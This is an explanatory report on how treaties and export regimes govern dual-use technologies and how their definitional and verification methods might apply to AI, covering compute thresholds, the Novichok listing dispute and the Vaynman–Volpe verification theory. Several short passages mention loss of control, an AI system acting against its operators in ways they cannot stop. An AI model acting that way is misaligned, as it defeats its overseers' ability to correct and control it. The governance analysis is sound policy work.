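# International agreements on dangerous dual-use technologies, and whether AI needs one broad agreement or one for each danger

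## Dual-use technologies and the agreements that govern them

A dual-use technology has both peaceful uses and military or terrorist ones. Since the early Cold War, states have made agreements meant to preserve the peaceful uses while preventing the dangerous ones, or at least slowing their spread. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes nuclear energy and also checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons followed over the next forty years. States also formed export-control groups and adopted a convention against using the environment as a weapon and a United Nations resolution aimed largely at terrorists.

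Governments and researchers are now studying these agreements for a model that would suit artificial intelligence (AI). One approach is to negotiate a separate agreement for each danger, such as weapons that choose their own targets or AI systems that help someone design a pathogen. Another is a single agreement on the technology itself. Either way, negotiators have to decide which states must join, which depends partly on how quickly AI capabilities spread beyond the first developers to other countries and groups.

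### What counts as dual use

Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent in the isotope uranium-235, while a bomb typically takes about 90 per cent. The same kind of centrifuge can produce either, and enriching uranium to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach bomb grade. Many chemicals also have both civilian and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent for inks and textile dyes, and it is also a precursor (an ingredient) of mustard gas. A general AI model, one trained for many kinds of task, can search a company's software for security flaws, either for the company to repair or for an intruder to exploit.

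Uranium and solvents can leave clues about their intended use. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or a dye works that orders ten times the solvent it needs, has reason to ask why. An AI model's file gives no such clue, because it is the same whoever runs it.

The usual definition of dual use comes from export control. *Double-edged tech*, a briefing from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, takes its wording from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states. It defines dual-use items as those, including software, that can serve both civilian and military purposes. According to the briefing, American rules on pathogen research extend the term to work that might affect public health, crops, animals or the environment, even when it has no military use. There is even less agreement on how the term applies to AI. A 2023 US executive order, which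 President Trump revoked in January 2025, referred to "dual-use" models, but the European Union's AI Act does not use the term for them.

Not every dual-use technology is general-purpose, meaning that most of the economy uses it, as with electricity or computing. Uranium enrichment is dual-use, but it has only a handful of applications, and a country that gives it up can still generate nuclear power by buying fuel from abroad. AI is both dual-use and general-purpose. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, calls AI an enabling technology with countless nonmilitary applications, and contrasts it on that ground with landmines and missiles. A state that gives up landmines loses a weapon, but it is hard to say what a state would lose by giving up AI because its uses keep growing in number.

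### Treaties, clubs, resolutions and declarations

A treaty legally binds the states that consent to it. Some treaties have only two parties, such as the START treaties that cut the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, while others include nearly every state in the world. A government usually joins in two steps. It first signs the treaty, which signals support but does not yet bind it to the full terms. It then ratifies the treaty by giving formal consent, often after a vote in parliament, and becomes a party. A state that missed the signing period can instead join in a single step, called accession.

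The gap between signing and ratifying can last for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, counts 189 parties and four states that signed but never ratified: Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria. Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. The fee can hardly be the obstacle, since the guide estimates Chad's share of the convention's costs at 64 dollars. (SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* puts the number of parties at 190, but the UN office services the convention, so its figure is the safer one.)

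A state can ratify a treaty and still not be bound by it, because a treaty binds its parties only once it enters into force. That happens when an agreed condition is met, usually a set number of ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead requires ratification by particular states named in an annex, according to *A Guide to International Disarmament Law*. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) reports that 178 states had formally consented to the treaty by April 2026. It is still not in force, because several of the named states have not ratified it.

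A protocol is a further treaty under a main one, and it binds only the states that join it separately. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, for example, is mostly procedure, and each of its protocols deals with a type of weapon. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025) lists 128 parties to the convention, but 111 to its protocol on blinding lasers and 99 to the one on explosives left behind after a war.

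Supplier groups are looser and are not based on treaties. Exporting states agree on lists of sensitive goods, then apply the lists through their own export laws. The four main groups are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which grew out of a Cold War export-control body and covers conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods.

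The fifteen members of the UN Security Council can also adopt resolutions that every UN member must obey without signing or ratifying them. The main example here is Resolution 1540, of 2004, which requires all states to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors.

Political declarations are among the weakest agreements because they have no legal force. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, for example, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the risks of advanced AI. CNAS adds that restraint can arise without any written agreement. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet that doubled as a saw for cutting wood, after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier found with one.

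Many of the bodies that run these instruments decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. This protects small states and reassures large ones, but it can also prevent needed changes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports accusations that Russia has used the rule to block updates to Wassenaar's control lists. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference every five years, and the one in spring 2026 ended without a consensus outcome, according to the United Nations' *NPT 2026* page. The treaty stays in force, but the conference produced no agreed statement of how to carry it out.

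### The main agreements side by side

| Agreement | In force or operating since | Members | What it covers | Does anyone inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | 191 | Spread of nuclear weapons; peaceful nuclear energy; disarmament | Yes, the IAEA |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | 189 | Germs and toxins held without a peaceful purpose, and the means to deliver them | No; parties are expected to send annual reports |
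| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 193 | Toxic chemicals and their precursors, unless for permitted purposes | Yes, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| Environmental modification convention | 1978 | 78 | Hostile manipulation of natural processes, such as the weather | No; a party can ask for a committee of experts |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 1983 | 128 (March 2025) | Particular weapons, one protocol at a time: mines, incendiaries, blinding lasers and others | No |
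| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 (2025) | Exports of nuclear and related dual-use goods | No |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 states and the EU (2025) | Exports useful for chemical or biological weapons | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 (2025) | Exports of missiles, drones and their parts | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 (2024) | Exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods, software included | No |
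| Security Council Resolution 1540 | 2004 | All 193 UN members | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors | No |

Nearly every agreement in the table starts from one weapon or one kind of harm. The biological and chemical conventions cover the weapons people might make, not biology or chemistry as a whole. The Non-Proliferation Treaty comes closest to governing a technology, since it deals with nuclear power as well as bombs, but it is still organized around the weapon. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers the widest range of goods, but its list is also based on military concerns.

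The agreements also apply at different stages of a weapon's development and use. CNAS distinguishes between limits on access to an underlying technology, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, bans on making or stockpiling a weapon, limits on how many a state may own, and restrictions on use in war. The environmental modification convention restricts only use. A state may learn to make rain and do so over its own fields, but it may not use rainmaking to injure another party if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe.

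That convention also shows that powerful sponsors do not guarantee wide membership. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1975, but half a century later UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* page lists only 78 parties and reports that 16 of the 48 signatories never ratified. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* list shows Iran, Iraq, Syria and Türkiye among those 16, and does not include France.

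A treaty can have many members and no inspectors. The biological and chemical weapons conventions have almost the same number of parties, but only the chemical one has an inspectorate.

An agreement with a narrow aim can still affect a wide range of civilian activity. The Chemical Weapons Convention aims to eliminate one class of weapon, yet its parties must declare ordinary industrial activity every year. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) covers what governments report about past work and about the coming year at commercial plant sites. IAEA inspectors visit civilian power reactors. Reports under the Biological Weapons Convention cover high-security laboratories, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease. So an AI agreement limited to pathogens, for example, might still affect most AI companies.

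### Where AI fits

The Centre for Future Generations found that, as of 2024, none of the widely accepted multilateral control lists named advanced AI models. Several lists include software for developing weapons, which might cover some models indirectly. But Wassenaar exempts software that is generally available to the public, and this exemption probably applies to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

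Updating a list would solve only part of the problem, because AI can do harm in quite different ways. It can be a component of a weapon, as when software in a drone picks out a target, which is a familiar kind of problem in arms control. It can also help someone make a weapon without becoming part of it, as a model might if it helped a chemist develop a nerve agent. Existing law already covers some of this, since a nerve agent made for war is illegal whether or not AI helped make it. The ministerial statement from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul cited the chemical and biological conventions and Resolution 1540 for this reason. Who should act is still unsettled. The Centre for Future Generations asks whether the OPCW or an AI regulator would act first on a model with such abilities, and whether the OPCW could detect those abilities at all.

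AI may also be dangerous without being used as a weapon. The usual example is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Wasil and colleagues point out that the states at the Bletchley summit acknowledged this sort of risk alongside deliberate misuse. None of the agreements in the table covers it, because they were all written for cases where a person or a government wants to do the harm, or at least wants the means to do it.

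A per-danger agreement is limited to one weapon, use or kind of harm, and regulates AI only where it contributes to that danger. A treaty on autonomous weapons, for example, would not cover medical software. A broad agreement covers the technology itself, whatever harm it might cause. It might set conditions on training any model above a certain size, without specifying whether the concern is pathogens, hacking or loss of control. States could also do both, starting with a general treaty and adding protocols on particular dangers later.

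Membership is a separate choice, since either kind of agreement could include a few countries or all of them. The table's examples range from 35 missile exporters to the 193 parties to the chemical convention. CNAS argues that arms control is more feasible when fewer countries need to agree, but that controls on weapons within reach of many states need wider agreement to last. An agreement among a few states might be enough while only a few can build the most capable AI systems. If others can soon build or copy those systems, a small agreement could leave out the states or groups that cause the harm. A global agreement would need support from governments that had no part in developing the technology and may want its benefits first.

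## How an agreement defines what it covers

Every agreement needs wording that separates what it restricts from what it doesn't. For dual-use technologies, drafters have mostly used five techniques: defining items by their purpose, listing them, setting a technical limit, describing the harm, or banning a way of using something while leaving the thing itself legal. Many treaties combine two or more techniques.

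### The purpose test

The Biological Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose and does not name specific germs. Its first article bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ..." (prophylactic means disease-preventing). A company may grow anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine, but a government that grows the same strain to fill bombs breaks the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview of the treaty, that the ban is therefore not absolute.

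The Chemical Weapons Convention works in much the same way. Article II, in the OPCW's text, treats toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses such as farming and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military activities that do not use toxicity as a weapon. For example, an air force may use hydrazine as rocket fuel, even though it is poisonous, because its purpose is to produce thrust.

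Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, a term unrelated to general-purpose technology. The rule is broad because it treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose, so the convention already covers poisons that haven't been invented yet.

A definition based on purpose is hard to apply because nobody can see a purpose. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, asks how officials can know whether someone intends a chemical as a weapon. Both conventions help somewhat by referring to types and quantities as well as intentions. A laboratory that tests gas masks could plausibly hold a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes.

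Equipment is harder to define. The biological convention also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery, but only those designed to spread germs or toxins for hostile purposes. A crop sprayer could spread anthrax, but it is designed for farming. When Switzerland joined, it reserved the right to decide for itself which items counted. The United States objected that no state should decide this alone, and argued that the test should be an item's design or intended capability. According to the ICRC, few items would meet that standard.

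### Lists, and the case of Novichok

With a list, a company or customs officer can look up a substance and see whether a rule applies without having to judge anyone's intentions. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or ingredients of weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could serve as weapons but also have small-scale peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses on a large scale.

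The schedules determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors may check, not what is illegal. The official text, reprinted in OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". This distinction matters when a list has gaps, as Schedule 1 did for more than twenty years.

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, report that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but chose not to raise them in the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of poison to anyone who might want one. Schedule 1 therefore listed no Novichok agents when the convention opened for signature in 1993.

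In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Both survived. In late June, in nearby Amesbury, Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent. Sturgess sprayed some on her wrists, became ill within 15 minutes and died nine days later. Britain accused Russia, which denied any involvement.

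The agent was not on any of the convention's schedules, but its use still broke the convention. It was a toxic chemical under Article II because it can kill by disrupting the nervous system. Assassination is not a permitted purpose, so the liquid in the perfume bottle was legally a chemical weapon. Costanzi and Koblentz confirm that the convention prohibited using these agents as weapons even before the schedules included them.

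Adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a year. In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two large families of them. Russia then proposed five groups of its own, including some chemicals that American researchers had studied as possible weapons during the Cold War. The OPCW's Executive Council backed the joint proposal but could not agree on the Russian one. Russia then objected to the joint proposal, which sent both to the full conference of parties. After Russia dropped a group that OPCW staff had judged unsuitable for Schedule 1, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019.

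The 2019 change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules was the first since the convention began. No government had to ratify it. Under the procedure described in OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019), it bound every party on 7 June 2020, 180 days after formal notice.

The agents were already illegal as weapons. Listing them meant that states had to declare facilities working with them and report planned activities each year. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals are exempt. States also did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that this could benefit Russia, which had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok work began.

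A list entry can cover one substance or billions. The molecules in the joint proposal have four places where a chemist can vary the attached groups of atoms. Kelle counts 880 options at each of two places and 386,760 combinations for the other two. That makes 880 × 880 × 386,760, or about 300 billion molecules, not counting any with ring-shaped groups.

In August 2020, about ten weeks after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent that was still not on the list. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April that Schedule 1 lacked a related family of agents. Kelle describes the agent used on Navalny as combining features of two existing entries, which appears to match that missing family. Alvira (2022) explains in *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* that the convention banned this agent too, because it is a toxic chemical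 with no legitimate use.

If the Chemical Weapons Convention banned only the chemicals on a list, the Novichok agents would have been legal until 2020, and the one used to poison Navalny would have been legal even then. The convention's purpose test covered them all. The convention deals with one danger, deliberate poisoning, but it can apply to any part of chemistry, including molecules that nobody has yet made. A treaty on one danger can therefore cover a very broad range of technology.

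The broad families have a practical drawback. A chemist can tell whether a molecule belongs to one, but Kelle doubts that most officials can. He and Alvira both discuss software that would let non-chemists check a substance against the lists. Alvira reported in 2022 that no single tool could yet do this.

### Technical limits

According to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), its members apply their strictest export controls to rockets and drones that can carry a payload of 500 kilograms more than 300 kilometres. The usual explanation for these limits is that an early nuclear warhead weighed at least 500 kilograms, and that 300 kilometres was about the shortest useful distance for a strategic strike.

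The buyer's intentions count for much less with these exports. The MTCR guidelines call for particular restraint on them "regardless of their purpose", with a strong presumption that a government will refuse them. The guidelines treat rockets that launch satellites the same way, because their technology is virtually identical to that of ballistic missiles. If only the stated purpose mattered, a space agency could buy such a rocket for peaceful use and its government could later turn it into a weapon.

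But manufacturers can stay just under a numerical limit. Russia advertised the export version of its Iskander missile as having a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, slightly below both limits. The regime's second category covers systems that can travel at least 300 kilometres with a lighter load, as well as many parts and materials, but members have more freedom to approve those exports. A complete rocket that cannot reach 300 kilometres falls outside both categories.

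The limit also covers equipment that exporters want to sell. Large surveillance drones can exceed it, although they fly much more slowly than cruise missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that in July 2020 the United States began treating some drones with top speeds below 800 kilometres per hour as if they belonged to the less restricted category, partly to increase sales. The thresholds of 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms did not change, but exceeding them no longer placed those drones under the stricter US export rules.

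### Effects

The environmental modification convention of 1976 defines the technology very broadly, as any technique that changes the earth, its atmosphere or outer space through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes. But it bans only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects".

The negotiators explained these words in a separate set of understandings, which the United Nations reproduces in its treaty series. "Widespread" means covering several hundred square kilometres. "Long-lasting" means lasting for months, or about a season. "Severe" means causing serious harm or significant disruption to people, the economy, natural resources or other things of value.

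Because the convention uses the word "or", an effect has to meet only one of its three conditions. The ICRC's factsheet, *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026), compares the convention with a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. That protocol bans methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment, so all three conditions must apply. Suppose an army created a storm that wrecked a small port overnight. The damage would be severe, but neither widespread nor long-lasting. Creating the storm could break the environmental modification convention if the port belonged to another party, but the damage would not meet the protocol's threshold.

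Wording based on effects can cover techniques that its drafters did not have in mind. In 1992 the parties to the Environmental Modification Convention confirmed that it covers military use of herbicides if the use meets the convention's other conditions. Those conditions create its gaps. The use must be hostile and must harm another party, which leaves out most of the world's states because they have not joined. The effects must also be widespread, long-lasting or severe, so smaller or shorter disruptions may fall outside the convention. Some states tried to clarify or remove this last requirement, both in the original negotiations and at later review conferences, but UNODA records that they could not reach consensus.

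Timing is also a problem. An inspector can measure a rocket before launch, but the area and duration of a disaster may not be clear until it has happened.

### Banning a use

An agreement can also ban a particular use of an object without banning the object itself. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agree "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare", but their police may use these agents, which include tear gas, against rioters.

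Such rules can be easier to accept because states keep the technology. CNAS credits part of the success of the ban on blinding lasers to its narrow scope, which still lets armed forces use lasers that temporarily dazzle an enemy. It also argues that a clear and simple rule works better than an ambiguous one because each side knows what to expect from the other.

A ban only on using a weapon lets states keep everything they need to break the ban. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* page, so governments could still develop and stockpile them. The 1972 convention was meant to close that gap. A use ban can also fail because it does not suit how a weapon works in practice. CNAS gives the example of early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare. States showed restraint at first but abandoned it when the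 limits proved hard to follow in combat.

### Five clauses for AI

The same techniques produce very different results when applied to AI. Suppose a treaty has to deal with three systems. The first is a general chatbot that can answer questions about virology and almost any other subject. It was trained with 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. The second is a specialised model that designs proteins for medicines but could also design a toxin. It was trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The third is a targeting system on a military drone, which needed far less computing power and can either recommend a target to an operator or attack on its own.

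Each clause below uses one technique. The clauses are illustrations, not proposals from any government.

| Technique | Possible clause | Chatbot | Protein-design model | Targeting system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose test | No party shall develop or keep an AI model except for peaceful purposes. | Allowed for ordinary use | Allowed for medicine, banned for weapons | Banned |
| List | Parties shall license exports of the AI models named in the annex. | Covered if named | Covered if named | Covered if named, but it may be secret |
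| Technical limit | Parties shall license every AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Effects | No party shall use AI in a way that causes widespread, long-lasting or severe harm to another party. | Covered if it causes such harm | Covered if it causes such harm | Covered if it causes such harm |
| Ban on a use | No party shall allow an AI system to attack a target without a human decision. | Not covered | Not covered | Banned when it attacks on its own |

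The purpose test in the table would ban almost all military AI, including software that helps shoot down incoming missiles. CNAS judged in 2022 that an absolute ban on military applications was likely infeasible. Drafters could narrow the clause to AI intended for making biological weapons. The clause would then exclude the targeting system but still cover the chatbot and the protein model whenever someone meant to use them to make such weapons.

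A purpose test would be harder to apply to AI than to chemicals. The quantity of a chemical can suggest what its owner intends, but a single copy of an AI model can serve a hospital and a weapons laboratory equally well. It is also unclear whose purpose should count, since a developer may have peaceful aims while one of its chatbot's millions of users is trying to grow a virus. The treaty would have to state whether the developer is responsible for that user, and what precautions are enough.

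A list of named models would soon be out of date, because developers release new versions every few months and anyone can modify and rename an open-weight model. The annex could instead describe a family, such as models trained mainly on protein or genetic sequences. This would cover the protein model and its successors, much as the newer chemical schedules cover related molecules. But it would not cover the chatbot, whose knowledge of virology comes from training on ordinary text.

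The effects clause is the only one of the five that could cover all three systems without mentioning how they work or what they are for. Because it does not require a hostile purpose, it could also cover accidents and loss of control. But it would apply late, and investigators might struggle to show what the AI contributed. If a terrorist consulted a chatbot, several textbooks and a former colleague before releasing a pathogen, it may be unclear how much the chatbot contributed.

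The ban on a use addresses the most worrying feature of the targeting system without restricting the other two systems. But the difference between legal and illegal operation could be a software setting, so a state could comply for years and then switch off the requirement for human approval in the first hour of a war.

### Compute thresholds

The figure for the technical limit in the table comes from the European Union's AI Act. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in a category of models with systemic risk. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

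A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six times the number of its parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^25, which is right at the threshold.

This measure is appealing because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas they cannot measure a model's abilities until at least part of the training is complete. Training on this scale also requires many expensive, specialised chips, so the rule affects a few large developers but not most small ones.

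But a model's danger depends on what it can do, and training compute is only a loose guide to that. Developers have generally obtained more capable models by using more compute, but the kind of training data also matters. The 2023 US executive order, now revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for AI models in general but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The protein model in the table would have exceeded the lower figure, although it used only a fiftieth of the compute in the European threshold.

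As algorithms and data improve, developers can get more capability from the same training compute, so more capable models gradually fall below a fixed threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120B. Both are below the European threshold, although the paper describes them as near-frontier at the time. A developer can also improve a finished model without adding to its training compute, by giving it tools or letting it work longer on each answer.

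Nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. A missile's range determines which cities it can hit, but no comparable calculation links 10^25 operations to a pathogen or a cyberattack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty, and they choose much lower limits of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP for their draft treaty because they think setting a threshold too high is worse than setting it too low.

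The EU law allows for some of this uncertainty. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model does not have high-impact capabilities. The European Commission can also place a smaller model in the stricter category based on other evidence, such as its test results or number of users, and can change the threshold itself. The Act would not cover the targeting system, whatever its size, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

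Used in this way, a compute threshold resembles the chemical schedules more than the ban on chemical weapons. It identifies which models to examine first, without determining which ones are dangerous. An AI treaty could use a threshold to decide which developers must report their work, and a purpose test or a use ban to define what is illegal. A developer who stayed below the threshold would avoid the reporting requirements but would still be bound by the ban, just as whoever poisoned Navalny broke the chemical convention even though the agent was not on its schedules.

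### Two meanings of broad

People who call an agreement narrow or broad may be referring to the harms it addresses or the technology it covers, and the choice of one does not determine the other.

| | Covers a small part of the technology | Covers most or all of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Addresses one harm** | The ban on blinding lasers | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
| **Addresses many harms** | Safety rules for AI models above a compute threshold | Safety rules for all AI models |

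The blinding laser ban is narrow in both the harm and the technology it covers, since it deals with one injury and one kind of laser. The Chemical Weapons Convention also deals with one kind of harm, but potentially covers any toxic chemical. Rules for the largest AI models might address several dangers, including cyberattacks, pathogens and loss of control, but would not apply to most AI models.

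This can make the labels "broad" and "narrow" misleading. A per-danger agreement on biological weapons with a purpose test would cover both the chatbot and the protein-design model if someone used them to make a pathogen. A broad agreement with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover the chatbot for every kind of harm, but not the protein-design model. A government worried mainly about engineered diseases might therefore get wider protection from the per-danger agreement, provided that someone could check whether others were complying.

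## How compliance is checked when civilian and military uses look alike

A government that gives up a weapon usually wants proof that its rivals have done the same. Getting that proof requires inspecting the rivals' factories, laboratories or bases, and the rivals may refuse because an inspection could reveal other secrets. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a theory of when states can solve this problem for dual-use technologies. They argue that the answer depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which they call distinguishability, and how widely a state's armed forces and economy use the technology, which they call integration. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses look alike, and their inspections expose more of a state's other secrets when the technology is widely used.

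### Detection and disclosure

Vaynman and Volpe use four criteria to judge how easily a technology's civilian and military uses can be told apart: its physical appearance, how much of the production process the civilian and military versions share, where and how states deploy it, and how fast an owner can convert it from one use to the other. A 1920s battleship had heavy guns and armour that no merchant ship carried, and converting one into the other was slow and costly. An enrichment plant looks the same whether its uranium is meant for a reactor or a bomb.

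Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and how cheap it is, since cheap technologies spread. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn about the country's nuclear programme but little about its tanks or aircraft. But inspectors checking that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones might also learn how many military drones the country could build in a war and which buildings an enemy could bomb to stop production.

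The two properties give four predictions:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects; little need for inspections, and little risk from them. Example: long-range missiles after 1970 | Modest prospects; states rely on their own intelligence or tightly limited inspections. Example: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects; states accept intrusive inspections of a narrow activity. Example: nuclear technology | Worst prospects; weak inspections miss cheating and strong ones expose too much. Example: cyber weapons |

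Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". They tested the predictions on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. They counted five of these twice, including rockets and drones, because they changed so much over time, which makes 29 episodes.

Only two episodes had the best prospects for agreement, long-range missiles after 1970 and space technology before 1970, and both produced agreements. Sixteen involved technologies that were widely used but whose military and civilian uses were easy to tell apart, and states agreed limits on many of them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, limited battleships without inspections. Six involved technologies whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart but which had few military uses. States reached agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not on early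 long-range rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles.

The remaining five technologies fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement covering any of them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

There are only five cases, and classifying them takes judgement, so reclassifying one or two would noticeably change the pattern. The theory also leaves out political differences between the cases. More convincing evidence comes from the Cold War, when the same two governments negotiated over both missiles and satellites.

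### Missiles and satellites

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to another continent, and the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. American reconnaissance satellites had found the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962, but this did not show what each rocket was for. The United States therefore asked for extensive inspections of missile and space facilities. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

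By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket had diverged. Missiles went into hardened underground silos, while space rockets grew larger, kept using liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites. American intelligence analysts could easily tell them apart in a 1971 estimate. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements of the 1970s limited long-range missiles. Each side checked the other's compliance by what diplomats called "national technical means", which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists as satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering.

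Vaynman and Volpe accept that other changes also made a deal more attractive or easier to monitor: the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, their arsenals had become more equal, and reconnaissance satellites had improved. But they point out that the 1971 estimate attributed the clearer picture to differences in the rockets and launch sites, not to better cameras.

Space technology changed in the opposite direction. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. When the American and Soviet governments discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans considered it civilian but struggled to find a way to prove that. In June 1979 the same governments signed the second SALT agreement on missiles but had made little progress on satellites.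 Hostility between them cannot fully explain the difference, because it affected both negotiations. Two further attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons failed in the 1980s.

### Does the theory apply to AI?

Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall into the dead zone. Any sign that a system was military would probably lie deep in its code, and states would refuse to reveal code that might also expose other weapons or commercial products. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI far more capable than people, applies their theory and also concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Vaynman and Volpe suggested that states might do better to regulate behaviour by watching for the effects of forbidden actions, but acknowledged that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

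Their data do not test this prediction directly. They left out technologies that are only components of weapons, only improve other weapons, or only do support work such as communications, as well as means of production. The data therefore exclude much of AI. An armed drone counts, but the software that recognises its targets does not, and neither does a general AI model that helps an army plan its supplies.

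Vaynman and Volpe found no international agreements that limit such technologies, so including them would have made agreements in the dead zone look even rarer. But they argue that this would have been misleading, because states had little to gain from limiting things like electricity. AI may be different, because a government that fears a rival's model could help terrorists or escape its developer's control has a reason to want limits on both sides.

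The theory also assumes that inspectors must tell military from civilian use, but some rules would not require this. If a treaty capped the size of all training runs, inspectors would need to know how large a run was, but not whether the model was for a hospital or an army. Inspections could still expose secrets, because a data centre may hold a company's most valuable models and its customers' private data. How far AI falls into the dead zone therefore depends partly on the rule and partly on whether inspectors can check compliance without seeing those secrets.

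### Counting nuclear material

Nuclear inspections are the usual model for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons and is digital and hard to detect. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful, partly because it shows which nuclear methods would fail for AI.

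The basic method for checking nuclear material is bookkeeping. A country declares its uranium and plutonium, and IAEA inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. For each plant, they take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is there now. The operator has to explain any difference.

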